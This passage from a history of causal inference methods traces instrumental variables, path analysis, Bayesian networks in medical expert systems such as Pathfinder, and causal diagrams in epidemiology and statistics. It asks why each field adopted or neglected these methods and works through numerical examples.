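Stock and Trebbi checked the methods by removing each known block in turn and predicting its author from the others. Both methods identified every block by one of the men. For the other man's blocks, one method was right every time and the other was right 90% of the time. They thought that 100% was unrealistically high. Both methods assigned all six appendix blocks and the three from the first chapter to Philip.

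The test identifies who wrote the sentences, not necessarily who had the idea. Stock and Trebbi also credited Philip with the idea, though more tentatively, partly because he had understood the problem since 1915 and did not thank Sewall anywhere in the book. Letters that Stock and Kerry Clark later obtained show that father and son worked out the two derivations together in the winter of 1925–26.

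### Neglect and rediscovery in economics

The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* rejected a paper by Philip on this work before the book came out. Philip was hardly an outsider. He had published in the journal often, and its editor, Frank Taussig, had been his adviser at Harvard and his superior at the Tariff Commission. A widely read 1927 article by E. J. Working on the same problem even cited Philip's 1915 review. Notation doesn't explain the neglect any better, because the first derivation needs only school algebra and a supply-and-demand diagram.

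Economists were also interested in the problem. In *Philip Green Wright, the Identification Problem in Econometrics, and Its Solution*, Stock (2011) lists other ways they dealt with it in the 1920s. Some ignored it. Others used data on individual households or adjusted the figures for other influences on demand. Moore assumed that farmers based each year's output on the previous year's price, so supply and demand were not determined at the same time. None of these approaches required finding a factor that shifted only the supply curve or only the demand curve.

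The lack of a foundation in probability theory may have mattered more. Leading statistical economists rejected probability theory as a basis for inference before the Second World War, according to Biddle's *Statistical Inference in Economics, 1920–1965* (2017). Philip's derivation sets ΣBD to exactly zero, when in a real sample it is only close to zero. Stock and Trebbi regard this as a minor slip for 1928, but without probability theory, a cautious reader had no way to tell how far off the estimate might be.

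The simplest explanation is that few economists read an appendix to a book about oils, but this cannot be the whole explanation. Father and son published the idea again in 1934, in a section of Sewall's long article in the *Annals of Mathematical Statistics*, and economists did not take up that version either, although many of them may not have read a journal of mathematical statistics. The 1934 version added that one instrument is enough if the shifts in supply and demand are uncorrelated. In the butter example, one can use weather to estimate the demand elasticity, calculate the demand shift D for each season from it, and then use D as the instrument for supply.

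Others then reinvented the method. Jan Tinbergen derived an equivalent estimator for a system of equations in 1930, apparently without knowing of Appendix B. Olav Reiersøl in 1941 and Roy Geary in 1943 independently introduced instrumental variables to solve a different problem, measurement error. Aldrich, in *Reiersøl, Geary and the Idea of Instrumental Variables*, finds something like the modern estimator in Geary's work but not in Reiersøl's. After the war the Cowles Commission, a research group that based economic statistics on probability theory, rediscovered the single-equation version, and by the late 1950s economists could combine several instruments. They were already using the method when the economist Arthur Goldberger drew attention back to Appendix B in 1972, 44 years after its publication.

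### Duncan and the sociologists

Hubert Blalock prepared sociologists for path analysis in *Causal Inferences in Nonexperimental Research* (1964), which taught them to test a causal diagram by checking for correlations it rules out. For instance, if X affects Z only through Y, X and Z should be uncorrelated among people with the same value of Y. Otis Dudley Duncan's 1966 article "Path Analysis: Sociological Examples" added Wright's coefficients.

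A year later Duncan and Peter Blau published *The American Occupational Structure*, which drew on a 1962 survey of about 20,000 men. The correlation between a man's occupational status and his father's was 0.405. Their path diagram splits this correlation as follows.

| Route from father's occupation to son's occupation | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.115 | 0.115 |
| Through the son's first job, but not his education | 0.224 × 0.281 | 0.063 |
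| Through the son's education | 0.279 × (0.394 + 0.440 × 0.281) | 0.144 |
| Through the father's education, which is correlated with the father's occupation | 0.516 × 0.310 × (0.394 + 0.440 × 0.281) | 0.083 |

Sociologists had long argued over whether fathers pass on their position directly or through schooling. Blau and Duncan could now measure both routes. The direct route accounted for 28% of the correlation and the son's own education for 36%. They could not have calculated these shares from a single correlation or from a regression that listed all the causes side by side.

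Computers helped process a survey of this size, but the path analysis did not require them. All the coefficients follow from ten correlations, so a patient person could work them out with a desk calculator, much as Barbara Burks had handled her adoption data in 1928. Burks, however, lacked a large profession working on the same question with the same kind of data.

Goldberger connected the two fields. In a 1972 *Econometrica* article, he showed economists that Wright's path models had much in common with their own systems of equations, and in 1973 he and Duncan edited a volume on such models. Even Geary returned to the subject in *The Method of Path Coefficients and OLS Regression* (1975), where he compared Wright's method with ordinary regression and praised Wright's main paper, by then more than 40 years old.

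In the same years, the Swedish statistician Karl Jöreskog developed LISREL, a computer program that estimates a whole diagram at once, including causes nobody measured directly. It also tests how well the diagram reproduces the observed correlations. LISREL probably helped the method spread, but it cannot explain why sociologists adopted it, because Duncan's article came several years earlier.

In economics, an insider explained a useful method in familiar terms and his colleagues still overlooked it, so such an explanation was not enough by itself. In sociology, the explanation came together with suitable data and an audience that could seldom run experiments, and nobody can tell from this one case which of the three mattered most.

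### Whether adoption outran the evidence

The method's success brought it new critics. In 1983 the mathematician Samuel Karlin and two colleagues attacked its use in human genetics. They objected that path analysis assumes effects are linear and additive, and that its results can mislead when they are not. Suppose a gene has two equally common variants, people eat one of two equally common diets regardless of their variant, and a trait appears in exactly those people whose diet matches their variant. The trait is then uncorrelated with either cause alone. A path diagram would give both arrows a coefficient of zero and attribute all the variation to other factors, though the gene and the diet together determine the trait completely. Karlin and his colleagues preferred to explore data with many displays and summary measures and to rely as little as possible on a model.

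Wright, then 93, defended the method in the same journal, and a group of geneticists who used it published a separate defence. Wright had long held that a path diagram is the investigator's own hypothesis. On that view, the hypothesis in the gene-and-diet case was wrong, and the remedy is a better one. This answer is fair in principle, but it helps only if investigators can discover that they are wrong. Karlin's alternative is also limited, because displays of data alone cannot separate the effects of heredity from those of a shared home.

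In 1987 David Freedman criticised a book by the sociologist Keith Hope on schooling and social mobility in Scotland and the United States. The journal printed Freedman's article with responses from Hope and others. Bengt Muthén, a specialist in path models, replied that better training in methods would make the models more credible, while the educational statistician David Rogosa sided with Freedman. Muthén's reply is reasonable, but researchers with better training would still lack any measurements missing from their data.

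Blau and Duncan's diagram contains no measure of ability or ambition. If either affected education with a coefficient of 0.4 and occupation with a coefficient of 0.3, it would add 0.12 to the correlation between them, which a reader of the diagram would attribute to schooling. Blau and Duncan knew about this problem. Their measured causes left 57% of the variation in occupation unexplained, and they wrote that the size of this remainder mattered less than whether the factors behind it were uncorrelated with the measured causes, which they could not check with their survey.

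Later researchers could not use LISREL to check which way the causal arrows ran, because diagrams with different arrows can fit the same data equally well. Suppose that X and Y have a correlation of 0.6, Y and Z one of 0.5, and X and Z one of 0.3. A diagram in which X causes Y and Y causes Z fits perfectly, since 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The fit is just as good if both arrows are reversed, or if Y causes both X and Z. A researcher who tests only one of these diagrams can easily mistake its good fit for confirmation. By 1984 Duncan himself was complaining, in *Notes on Social Measurement*, about colleagues who treated computing as if it were research.

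Freedman's verdict that path models had produced little new understanding is hard to test, and it seems too harsh on the 1967 study, which at least showed sociologists clearly which associations they had to explain. But he was right that path models had spread further than the evidence for reading them causally justified. Few users could test their diagrams as Wright had tested his on inbred guinea pigs.

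Economists went through something similar with instrumental variables. Angrist (2011), in *Instrumental Variables in Action*, argues that they often chose instruments casually from the 1940s to the 1980s, although Philip Wright had written that the method's success depends on finding suitable external factors. In a 1949 demand study, Geary used 15 series as instruments and wrote that they "need not be particularized here".

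Angrist chose an instrument more carefully in his own study of Vietnam veterans. Men who served may have differed from other men in ways that also affected their pay, so he used the draft lottery as an instrument. Eligibility for the draft lowered average earnings in the 1980s by about $400 a year and raised the chance of having served by about 0.16. If eligibility affected earnings only through service, then service reduced the earnings of men who served because they were eligible by about $400/0.16 = $2,500 a year. That assumption could fail if, for example, some men stayed in college to avoid the draft. But the lottery assigned eligibility at random, so ability and ambition could not have determined who was eligible, whereas Blau and Duncan had no such random assignment for schooling.

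## Bayesian networks in artificial intelligence

A Bayesian network is a graph of variables and arrows that stores a joint probability distribution (the probability of every combination of values) as a set of small local tables. It resembles Wright's path diagrams, but its variables can be yes-or-no questions, and it uses a table of probabilities for each variable instead of a coefficient for each arrow. Judea Pearl published an early version in 1982. About ten years later, pathologists were using a commercial program that grew out of this work, whereas path analysis took 48 years to reach sociologists.

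### The case against probability

In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who wanted to base AI on logic, argued that people usually lack the information needed to assign numerical probabilities. Programmers who interviewed experts had the same problem. In *Methodological Simplicity in Expert System Construction* (1983), Doyle mentions "the difficulty of committing informants to particular conditional probabilities", though he extends the complaint to the main alternative to probability.

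The number of probabilities required was a bigger problem. A full probability table for n yes-or-no variables has 2ⁿ entries, which must add up to 1, so someone has to supply 2ⁿ − 1 of them. For 20 variables, that is 1,048,575. Edward Purcell, Pearl's first graduate student, recalls in *Fond Memories From an Old Student* that the builders of early expert systems (programs that apply a specialist's knowledge) dismissed probability because they assumed they would need all these numbers.

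Medical researchers had already simplified the problem by assuming that a patient has exactly one of the listed diseases and that, once the disease is known, the findings are independent of one another. This model, known as simple Bayes, needs only the frequency of each disease and the probability of each finding in each disease. According to the history in Heckerman's *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (1991), most of the early programs performed well, and several diagnosed patients more accurately than experienced physicians.

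But these programs covered few diseases, and one group found that adding more findings made its program less accurate, because the findings were not independent. Suppose two findings always occur together, and each is four times as likely with the disease as without it. Together they are still four times as likely, which raises an even chance of disease to 80%. Simple Bayes multiplies the two ratios to get 16, which raises the same even chance to 94%.

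Researchers in the early 1970s therefore thought they had to choose between an inaccurate model and an impossibly large table. In the foreword to Heckerman's book, the physician and computer scientist Edward Shortliffe gives four reasons why they gave up on probability: the false independence assumptions, the work of getting so many numbers from experts, the difficulty of revising those numbers afterwards, and the amount of computation required. These objections were practical and, given the methods of the time, largely correct.

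### Certainty factors

Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan had developed the best-known alternative, certainty factors, for MYCIN, a program that diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended treatment. MYCIN stored its knowledge as rules of the form "if this evidence, then that hypothesis". Each rule had a number between −1 and 1 specifying how much the evidence should change belief in the hypothesis.

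One of Heckerman's examples concerns personality. Liking parties supports the hypothesis that someone is an extrovert with a factor of 0.8, and liking solo backpacking trips counts against it with a factor of −0.5. For factors of opposite sign, MYCIN added the two and divided by 1 minus the smaller absolute value:

(0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

If evidence supported someone being an extrovert with a certainty factor of 0.6, and being an extrovert supported doing social work with a factor of 0.4, MYCIN's method multiplied the two to get 0.24. This took little computation, and programmers could add a rule without revising the others. Shortliffe and Buchanan defended the method by showing that MYCIN performed as well as experts in the field.

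The meaning of the numbers was less clear. Their creators had defined a positive factor as the fraction by which evidence closes the gap between a hypothesis's probability and 1, and a negative factor as the fraction by which evidence reduces that probability. In 1985, Heckerman's *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* showed that this definition makes the final probability depend on the order of the evidence. For example, a hypothesis might start with a probability of 0.4 and have two pieces of evidence, with factors of 0.7 and −0.5. If the favourable evidence comes first, the probability rises to 0.82 and then falls to 0.41. If it comes second, the probability falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.76. MYCIN's formula for combining factors gave the same result in either order, so it could not follow from the definition.

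Heckerman found other definitions that did fit the formula for combining evidence. They all required the pieces of evidence to be independent of one another both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. Simple Bayes requires independence only within each disease. AI researchers had rejected simple Bayes for its unrealistic assumptions, then adopted a method whose stronger assumptions went unnoticed because nobody had written them down.

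### Storing a distribution in small tables

Pearl took his idea from a paper he read in the late 1970s, in which the psychologist David Rumelhart argued that readers use letters to work out words and, at the same time, use their expectations about words to work out letters. Neither certainty factors nor the methods of PROSPECTOR, an expert system for mineral exploration, could handle inference in both directions. Nilsson recounts in *Questions and Answers* that Pearl set out to achieve this with ordinary probability.

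*Bayesian Networks* (Darwiche, 2010) illustrates the result with a fire alarm example that has six variables. Fire (F) causes smoke (S), and either fire or tampering (T) can set off the alarm (A). The alarm makes people leave the building (L), and someone may report that they are leaving (R).

By the rules of probability, one can always write a joint distribution as a product in which each variable depends on all those before it in some chosen order:

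P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

This saves nothing by itself. The saving comes from an assumption about the arrows. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows pointing directly to it. Once their values are known, the variable must be independent of everything except its own direct and indirect effects. If causes come before effects in the order, each factor then needs only the parents:

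P(F, T, S, A, L, R) = P(F) P(T) P(S | F) P(A | F, T) P(L | A) P(R | L).

A yes-or-no variable with k yes-or-no parents needs 2ᵏ numbers, one for each combination of the parents' values. The alarm network needs 1 + 1 + 2 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 12 numbers, while a full table needs 63. A network of 20 such variables with at most three parents each needs at most 20 × 8 = 160 numbers, while a full table needs 1,048,575.

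A person can also think about each of these numbers, such as the chance that the alarm sounds during a fire. This weakens McCarthy and Hayes's objection but doesn't refute it, because somebody still has to supply the 160 numbers. The network needs fewer numbers than the full table only because some arrows are missing. If every variable directly affected all the later ones, it would need just as many.

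Darwiche's table gives the alarm a 99% chance of sounding in a fire without tampering, 85% with tampering but no fire, 50% with both, and 0.01% with neither. Smoke appears in 90% of fires and 1% of the time otherwise. With invented starting probabilities of 1% for fire and 2% for tampering, the network gives these results:

| What is known | Probability of fire | Probability of tampering |
|---|---|---|
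| Nothing | 1% | 2% |
| The alarm is sounding | 37% | 63% |
| The alarm is sounding and there is smoke | 98% | 3% |

Smoke has no direct connection with tampering, but once an alarm has sounded, seeing smoke makes tampering much less likely because a fire would explain the alarm. Under Wright's rule for tracing paths, two causes of a common effect need not be correlated. This holds here before anyone hears the alarm, but once they have, evidence for one cause counts against the other. In a system like MYCIN, a rule leading from the alarm to tampering would keep the same certainty factor whether or not anyone had seen smoke.

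### Message passing

Small tables are of little use if a program has to rebuild the full table to answer a question. Pearl's 1982 paper, "Reverend Bayes on Inference Engines", showed how to avoid rebuilding it when the graph is a tree, in which each variable has at most one parent. In this method, each variable exchanges short lists of numbers, called messages, with its neighbours.

Suppose nobody has tampered with the alarm, so only fire affects it. People leave the building in 90% of cases when the alarm sounds and in 1% of cases when it does not (these figures are also invented). Someone sees people leaving.

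1. The message from "leaving" to "alarm" is the pair (0.9, 0.01), which gives the probability of the observation with and without an alarm.
2. The message from "alarm" to "fire" averages over whether the alarm sounded. If there is a fire, the observation has a probability of 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.891. If there is none, it has a probability of 0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.9999 × 0.01 = 0.0101.
3. At "fire", the program multiplies these by the starting probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The probability of fire is now 47%.
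4. The message from "fire" to "smoke" carries the new probability downwards. The probability of smoke becomes 0.47 × 0.9 + 0.53 × 0.01, or 43%, up from about 2%.

The first three steps reason from effect to cause and the last from cause to effect, as Pearl wanted. Each step uses only one local table, so the work grows roughly in proportion to the number of variables instead of doubling with each new one.

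The method is exact on a tree because only one route connects any two variables. If smoke could also make people leave, evidence about fire would travel by two routes, and the program might count it twice. In 1988 the statisticians Steffen Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter published a general solution, which merges variables into overlapping groups that form a tree and then passes messages between the groups. The amount of computation depends mainly on the size of the largest group. A group of ten yes-or-no variables has a table of 1,024 entries, but a group of 30 has more than a billion. Two years later Gregory Cooper proved that exact calculation in arbitrary networks is NP-hard, so nobody should expect a method that is fast on all of them. The objection that the calculations required too much computation was therefore still correct for some networks.

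### How probability came back

Pearl extended his method beyond trees in a 1986 paper and brought the work together in a 1988 book, *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*. Other researchers defended probability more directly. Peter Cheeseman's 1985 paper "In Defense of Probability" argued that probability theory is sufficient for reasoning under uncertainty and that its critics had misunderstood it. Many of these critics took a probability to be a frequency, which one can know only from a large body of data. Cheeseman considered it a degree of belief, which an expert could supply by judgement, though that judgement could be wrong. This was the most direct answer to McCarthy and Hayes.

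In the same year, researchers studying uncertainty in AI started their own workshop. It gave papers on probability a regular audience, but Heckerman reports that at each of the first three workshops somebody argued that the choice of method makes little difference to the performance of a large, real system. Settling that question required running different methods on the same system.

### Pathfinder

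Heckerman and his colleagues at Stanford and the University of Southern California began building such a system, called Pathfinder, in 1983. It helped pathologists identify diseases from lymph node samples. Mistakes are common in this work and can be fatal. In studies that Heckerman cites, nonspecialists disagreed with experts in up to half of cases. A patient whose Hodgkin's disease is mistaken for a harmless infection may miss treatment that would probably have cured it.

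The team's first method was loosely inspired by Dempster-Shafer theory, which lets some belief stay uncommitted between hypotheses. They later switched the program to simple Bayes without telling their expert, the pathologist Bharat Nathwani. After a few cases he said, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!"

Heckerman tested this impression in a 1988 study, *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*. He compared simple Bayes with the team's original method and with a method closely related to certainty factors. All three used the same probabilities from Nathwani. Heckerman drew 26 old cases at random from a library of referrals, with no diagnosis repeated, and a trainee pathologist recorded what was visible under the microscope. Nathwani then rated each method's output from 0 to 10, without knowing which method had produced it.

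Heckerman also estimated the harm from wrong diagnoses. For each combination of true disease and diagnosis, Nathwani judged what risk of immediate death he would accept to avoid it, measured in micromorts (one-in-a-million chances of death). The loss in the table is the extra harm compared with the best diagnosis available from the same observations. The ratings and losses are averages, weighted by how common each disease is.

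| Method | Expert's rating | Loss in micromorts | Cases matching the best diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes | 8.52 | 831 | 17 of 24 |
| Relative of certainty factors | 7.33 | 831 | 17 of 24 |
| Original Pathfinder method | 0.03 | 10,587 | 12 of 24 |

The choice of method can matter. Using the original method instead of simple Bayes was equivalent to accepting an additional risk of death of about 1 in 100. But Heckerman described the original method as the work of novices, and it ignored evidence against a disease, so we can infer little about Dempster-Shafer theory in general from its failure.

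The comparison with certainty factors is much closer. The two methods led to equally good diagnoses and differed only in their ratings, at a significance level of 0.07, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. Heckerman also dropped two of the 26 cases because Nathwani found the observations confusing. In both, simple Bayes and the method related to certainty factors had given every disease a probability of zero, so dropping these cases made both methods look better.

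However, there is a mathematical reason to expect certainty factors to do worse. Suppose three diseases start out equally likely, and one kind of finding has a probability of 0.8 in the first disease, 0.6 in the second and 0.2 in the third. After ten such findings, simple Bayes gives the first disease about 95% and the second 5%. The method related to certainty factors compares each disease with the average of the other two. Both leading diseases do well in that comparison, so the method gives them about 57% and 43%. With more such findings, it approaches an even split between them.

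Simple Bayes, which researchers had given up in the 1970s, performed best in 1988. It did well partly because the team had merged obviously related findings into single variables. The study therefore supports using probability, but it did not test networks that represent dependence between findings.

Heckerman ran that test in his 1991 book. At first he and Nathwani failed to draw a network for more than 60 diseases and 100 findings. They succeeded after Heckerman found a way to build it from comparisons between pairs of similar diseases. He also let Nathwani group diseases for which a finding had the same probability, which cut the number of probabilities required from 75,000 to 14,000. The new version took about 40 more hours to build than the simple Bayes version.

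On 53 referred cases, Nathwani gave the network an average rating of 8.94 and simple Bayes 7.99, a difference that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Heckerman examined the 12 cases in which the network scored much higher. Only three gained directly from representing dependence between the observed findings. In five others, Nathwani had given better probabilities because the network let him consider one finding at a time given another. Two improved for a reason unrelated to the network, which was that he had learned more about the diseases since building the old version.

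These ratings measure agreement with the expert who supplied the program's knowledge. When Heckerman's team used the patients' true diseases as the standard, errors by the nonspecialist who read the slides completely hid the difference between the two versions. There is good evidence that the network handled the expert's knowledge better, but only weak evidence that patients would have received better diagnoses. Even so, *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* found the program as accurate as its expert, and practising pathologists and trainees used a commercial version, Intellipath.

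Pathfinder persuaded Shortliffe that formal probability was practical. He wrote in the foreword that most earlier work on networks had bothered him because it was theoretical, and that the concerns of the 1970s would stand until someone had validated a large, efficient system. He was praising a student from his own laboratory, but he was also giving up certainty factors, a method he had helped to invent. Heckerman and Shortliffe later recommended Bayesian networks, also known as belief networks, in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* as a way to overcome many of the limitations of certainty factors.

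### Influence diagrams

The decision analysts Ronald Howard and James Matheson drew such graphs before Pearl did. In 1981 they introduced influence diagrams, which show uncertain quantities, the choices open to someone, and the value of the possible outcomes. In Pathfinder's diagram, for example, the patient's disease is an uncertain quantity and the diagnosis is a choice, and together they determine how well the patient fares. An influence diagram without choices or values is a Bayesian network.

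In a 2005 note, *Influence Diagrams*, Pearl asked why influence diagrams, which predate Bayesian networks, had only mildly influenced research into automated reasoning. He named four useful features of graphical models: they store probabilities in separate pieces, come with a systematic way to build them, show explicitly which variables are independent, and allow efficient calculation. He argued that the original influence diagrams lacked a formal basis for these features, whereas he and others had defined Bayesian networks directly in terms of them. Pearl was explaining why his own invention had done better than a rival's, so his account needs checking.

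This is partly correct. Proofs about independence in influence diagrams came later, when Smith (1989), in *Influence Diagrams for Statistical Modelling*, made Howard and Matheson's results rigorous and extended them. Scott Olmsted's 1983 thesis and a 1986 paper by Ross Shachter introduced procedures for solving the diagrams automatically, and both appeared after Pearl's first paper on message passing.

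But Heckerman credits influence diagrams, not Pearl's networks, with reviving probability in expert systems. He thought most people found them intuitive, and he used them to explain how Pathfinder could avoid both simple Bayes and the full table. Howard was his adviser, which may have influenced both his vocabulary and whom he credited. Craig Boutilier also disagrees with Pearl. In *The Influence of Influence Diagrams on Artificial Intelligence* (2005), he calls the effect of influence diagrams on AI research "substantial". He stresses their importance for decision-making, while Pearl was writing about automated reasoning, so the two judgements are partly compatible.

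Efficient calculation is the most likely of Pearl's four features to have made the difference. Heckerman's group was using influence diagrams before Smith published his proofs, so incomplete foundations did not stop people who already knew the method. But nobody could run a large diagnosis program without a way to compute its answers. Pathfinder handled most findings in under a second but needed almost 20 minutes for some, because its calculations did not fully exploit the network's structure.

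The audiences also differed. Howard and Matheson wrote for analysts who built a model with a client to make one expensive decision, and their article appeared in a consulting firm's collection in 1984. Pearl presented his 1982 paper at the main American AI conference, to people who needed programs that could handle many cases. Because Pearl had both a fast algorithm and the right audience, this comparison doesn't show how much each one mattered.

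### How far "ignored" fits

AI researchers had read about probability, tried it, and explained why they rejected it. Their objections to simple Bayes and to full tables were sound, and nobody had yet shown them how to represent the cases in between. They were wrong to think that certainty factors avoided the same assumptions, but Heckerman didn't show this until about ten years after Shortliffe and Buchanan published the method. AI researchers also read the work on Bayesian networks, though it met resistance. AIWS's *Introduction for the Section "Modern Causal Inference"* claims that leading AI researchers adopted probability within a few years of Pearl's 1988 book. This is an admiring account, but Shortliffe's change of mind in 1991 is consistent with it.

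Pearl was also hardly an outsider. He had taught AI since at least 1972 and published a well-regarded book on search methods in 1984. Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter are a better test, because they were statisticians. By 1991 Heckerman was considering their algorithm to speed up Pathfinder, so the boundary between the fields did little to delay it. Unfamiliar notation also caused little delay. Some critics accused Pearl of "substituting mathematics for clarity", but he thought that turning diagrams into mathematical objects had made them acceptable in practical systems.

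Several things probably helped Bayesian networks gain acceptance in AI. Builders of expert systems already had to deal with uncertainty, so Pearl did not need to persuade them that the problem mattered. The workshop brought supporters and sceptics together, and the statisticians supplied an algorithm for graphs with loops. Running programs also helped, and their effect is the best documented, because Shortliffe later wrote that Heckerman's work on Pathfinder had convinced him. A program can be tested against its rivals on new cases, as Pathfinder was, even if people disagree about whether its arrows represent real causes. Pearl had no such test to offer when he later asked other fields to accept causal diagrams. He wrote that winning over AI had been "a picnic" by comparison, in a remark quoted in A History of AI's *Belief Propagation*.

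## Causal diagrams in epidemiology, statistics and economics

A causal diagram is a graph without cycles whose arrows stand for direct causes. Researchers use it to work out which causal effects they can estimate from their data. Pearl developed the method from Bayesian networks. In the 1990s he began presenting it to epidemiologists, statisticians and economists, reaching all three fields within a few years. Epidemiologists adopted it slowly, many statisticians had doubts about it, and most economists have not used it.

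### Observing a variable and setting it

A Bayesian network shows how to update probabilities after an observation. In the fire alarm network, hearing the alarm raises the probability of fire from 1% to 37%. But if an engineer sets off the alarm with a test button, the noise is not evidence of fire, and the probability stays at 1%.

*Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) gave a rule for the second case. Each variable in a diagram has an equation that determines it from its parents and some random influences. An intervention replaces the equation for the variable being set with the chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged. In the network, this removes one local table from the product. Pearl first wrote this operation as "set" and later as "do". In the later notation, P(fire | do(alarm)) is 1%, while P(fire | alarm) is 37%.

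Researchers often want to know P(y | do(x)) when their data come from a world in which nobody set X. The danger is a back-door path, which connects X to Y and starts with an arrow pointing into X. Such a path can make X and Y correlated even if X has no effect on Y. If a set of variables Z contains no effects of X and blocks every back-door path, then

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z), summed over the values z.

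Here is an invented example with 2,000 patients, in which doctors gave a drug mainly to the severe cases.

| | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 180 of 200 (90%) | 640 of 800 (80%) |
| Severe cases | 400 of 800 (50%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| All patients | 580 of 1,000 (58%) | 720 of 1,000 (72%) |

The bottom row suggests that the drug lowers the recovery rate by 14 points. But severity affects both treatment and recovery, so it opens a back door. Half the patients are severe cases, and the formula gives

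P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70%
P(recovery | do(no drug)) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 60%.

The drug raises the recovery rate by 10 points. If patients had instead taken the drug at random, and doctors had recorded severity after the drug made some cases severe, the table could be the same. But severity would then be an effect of the drug, there would be no back-door path, and the 14-point loss would be the drug's real effect. We can't tell from the data alone which analysis is right, because the two causal diagrams differ only in the direction of the arrow between severity and the drug.

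Arrowheads also determine which variables block a path. Adjusting for a common cause or a step in a chain blocks the path. A variable where two arrowheads meet, called a collider, blocks the path until we adjust for it, which is why hearing the alarm opened the path between fire and tampering.

### The same assumptions in potential outcomes

Many statisticians already used a different notation, which Donald Rubin had developed in the 1970s from Jerzy Neyman's work on experiments. Each patient has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the drug and Y(0) without it, and nobody can observe both. The average effect of the drug is the average of Y(1) − Y(0). To estimate it from the table above, one assumes that among patients of equal severity, treatment is independent of the potential outcomes. Rubin and Paul Rosenbaum called a version of this assumption ignorability. The assumption leads to the same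 adjustment formula and the same answer of 10 points.

Pearl pointed out this agreement in 1995. In his reply to comments on the paper, he gave two rules for translating a diagram into potential outcomes. If there is no arrow from A to B, setting A while holding B's parents fixed does not change B's potential outcomes. If no hidden common cause connects two variables, their potential outcomes are independent. The sociologist Michael Sobel objected that ignorability and the back-door condition are equivalent only under a further assumption linking the two notations. Pearl agreed and argued that his rules supplied it.

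Some things are still easier in one notation than in another. Stephen Fienberg, Clark Glymour and Peter Spirtes commented that even experts have trouble judging which independence statements follow from their assumptions. They had heard many statistically trained people deny that two independent quantities become dependent when you condition on their noisy sum. In a diagram the sum is a collider, so the reader can see that conditioning on it creates the dependence.

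### Epidemiology

*Causal Diagrams for Epidemiologic Research* (Greenland, Pearl and Robins, 1999) introduced the method in the journal *Epidemiology*. Sander Greenland and James Robins worked in epidemiology departments, and Robins had published an equivalent theory without diagrams in 1986. The paper starts from a checklist its readers knew: a confounder is a cause of the disease, is associated with the exposure, and is not an effect of either.

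Their example is a study of whether antihistamines affect asthma in schoolchildren. Air pollution and the child's sex both affect how reactive the airways are. Pollution and reactivity affect who gets antihistamines, while sex, reactivity and antihistamines affect asthma. The researcher has to adjust for reactivity and also for pollution or sex, because reactivity is a collider between pollution and sex. If boys have more reactive airways, then among children with reactive airways, those who breathe clean air are more likely to be boys than those who breathe polluted air. Adjusting for reactivity alone therefore links antihistamines to asthma through pollution and sex. A checklist that considers one variable at a time can miss this, because sex influences antihistamine use only through reactivity, and pollution has no direct effect on asthma.

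The same three people also wrote a paper for statisticians that year. *Confounding and Collapsibility in Causal Inference* (Greenland, Robins and Pearl, 1999) noted that most statistics texts contained little or nothing about confounding in nonexperimental studies. Epidemiologists, by contrast, already had a name for the problem and a procedure that the diagrams could correct.

Even so, uptake was slow. *Reporting of Confounder Selection in Observational Studies* examined 623 studies from ten leading medical and epidemiological journals and recorded how each chose its confounders.

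| Year | Studies that used a causal model | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 0 of 228 | 0% |
| 2013 | 5 of 231 | 2% |
| 2023 | 37 of 164 | 23% |

Of these 42 studies, 35 used a diagram and seven explained their causal model in words. In 2023, 41% of studies still gave no reason for their choice of confounders. Diagrams are more common where researchers say more about causes. *Gaps in the usage and reporting of multiple imputation* reviewed 130 observational papers with causal questions, most of them from two epidemiology journals, and found diagrams in 31%.

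Many researchers who mention a diagram do not follow its rules. *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders* (Tennant, Murray and colleagues, 2020) found 234 health studies from 1999 to 2017 that reported using a causal diagram, nearly three quarters of them published from 2015 onwards. Only 62% made a diagram available, 21% stated which effect they wanted to estimate, and none reported checking the diagram against the data. The median diagram had 12 variables and 29 arrows. A diagram of that size leaves out 37 of 66 possible arrows, and each omission is a claim that one variable has no direct effect on another. Only 6% of the available diagrams came with a citation supporting any of their arrows.

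The latest figures are no better. *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals* (Deng and Du, 2026) studied 72 diagrams from four top medical journals and found that in 39 cases the researchers' adjustments did not match their own diagram. In 19 they failed to adjust for every confounder it showed, mostly because they lacked the data, and in 23 they adjusted for variables it did not call for. Only three diagrams showed a collider, although the warning about colliders is much of what diagrams add to the old checklist. Deng and Du did not measure how much the mismatches changed the results. But researchers are only using a formal method if they follow its rules, and by that standard uptake is well below 23%.

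### Statistics

Pearl's 1995 paper appeared in Karl Pearson's old journal, *Biometrika*, with nine comments by 13 people. Robins called the rules for working with diagrams "remarkable and path-breaking". David Freedman, who had criticised path models for years, thought the gain in clarity was appreciable but said the next step had to be testing the assumptions. He doubted that a real intervention would leave the other equations unchanged. Pearl answered that they stay the same by definition in a hypothetical intervention, and that an investigator should model any side effects of a real one. This answer is consistent, but it leaves the investigator to find the side effects.

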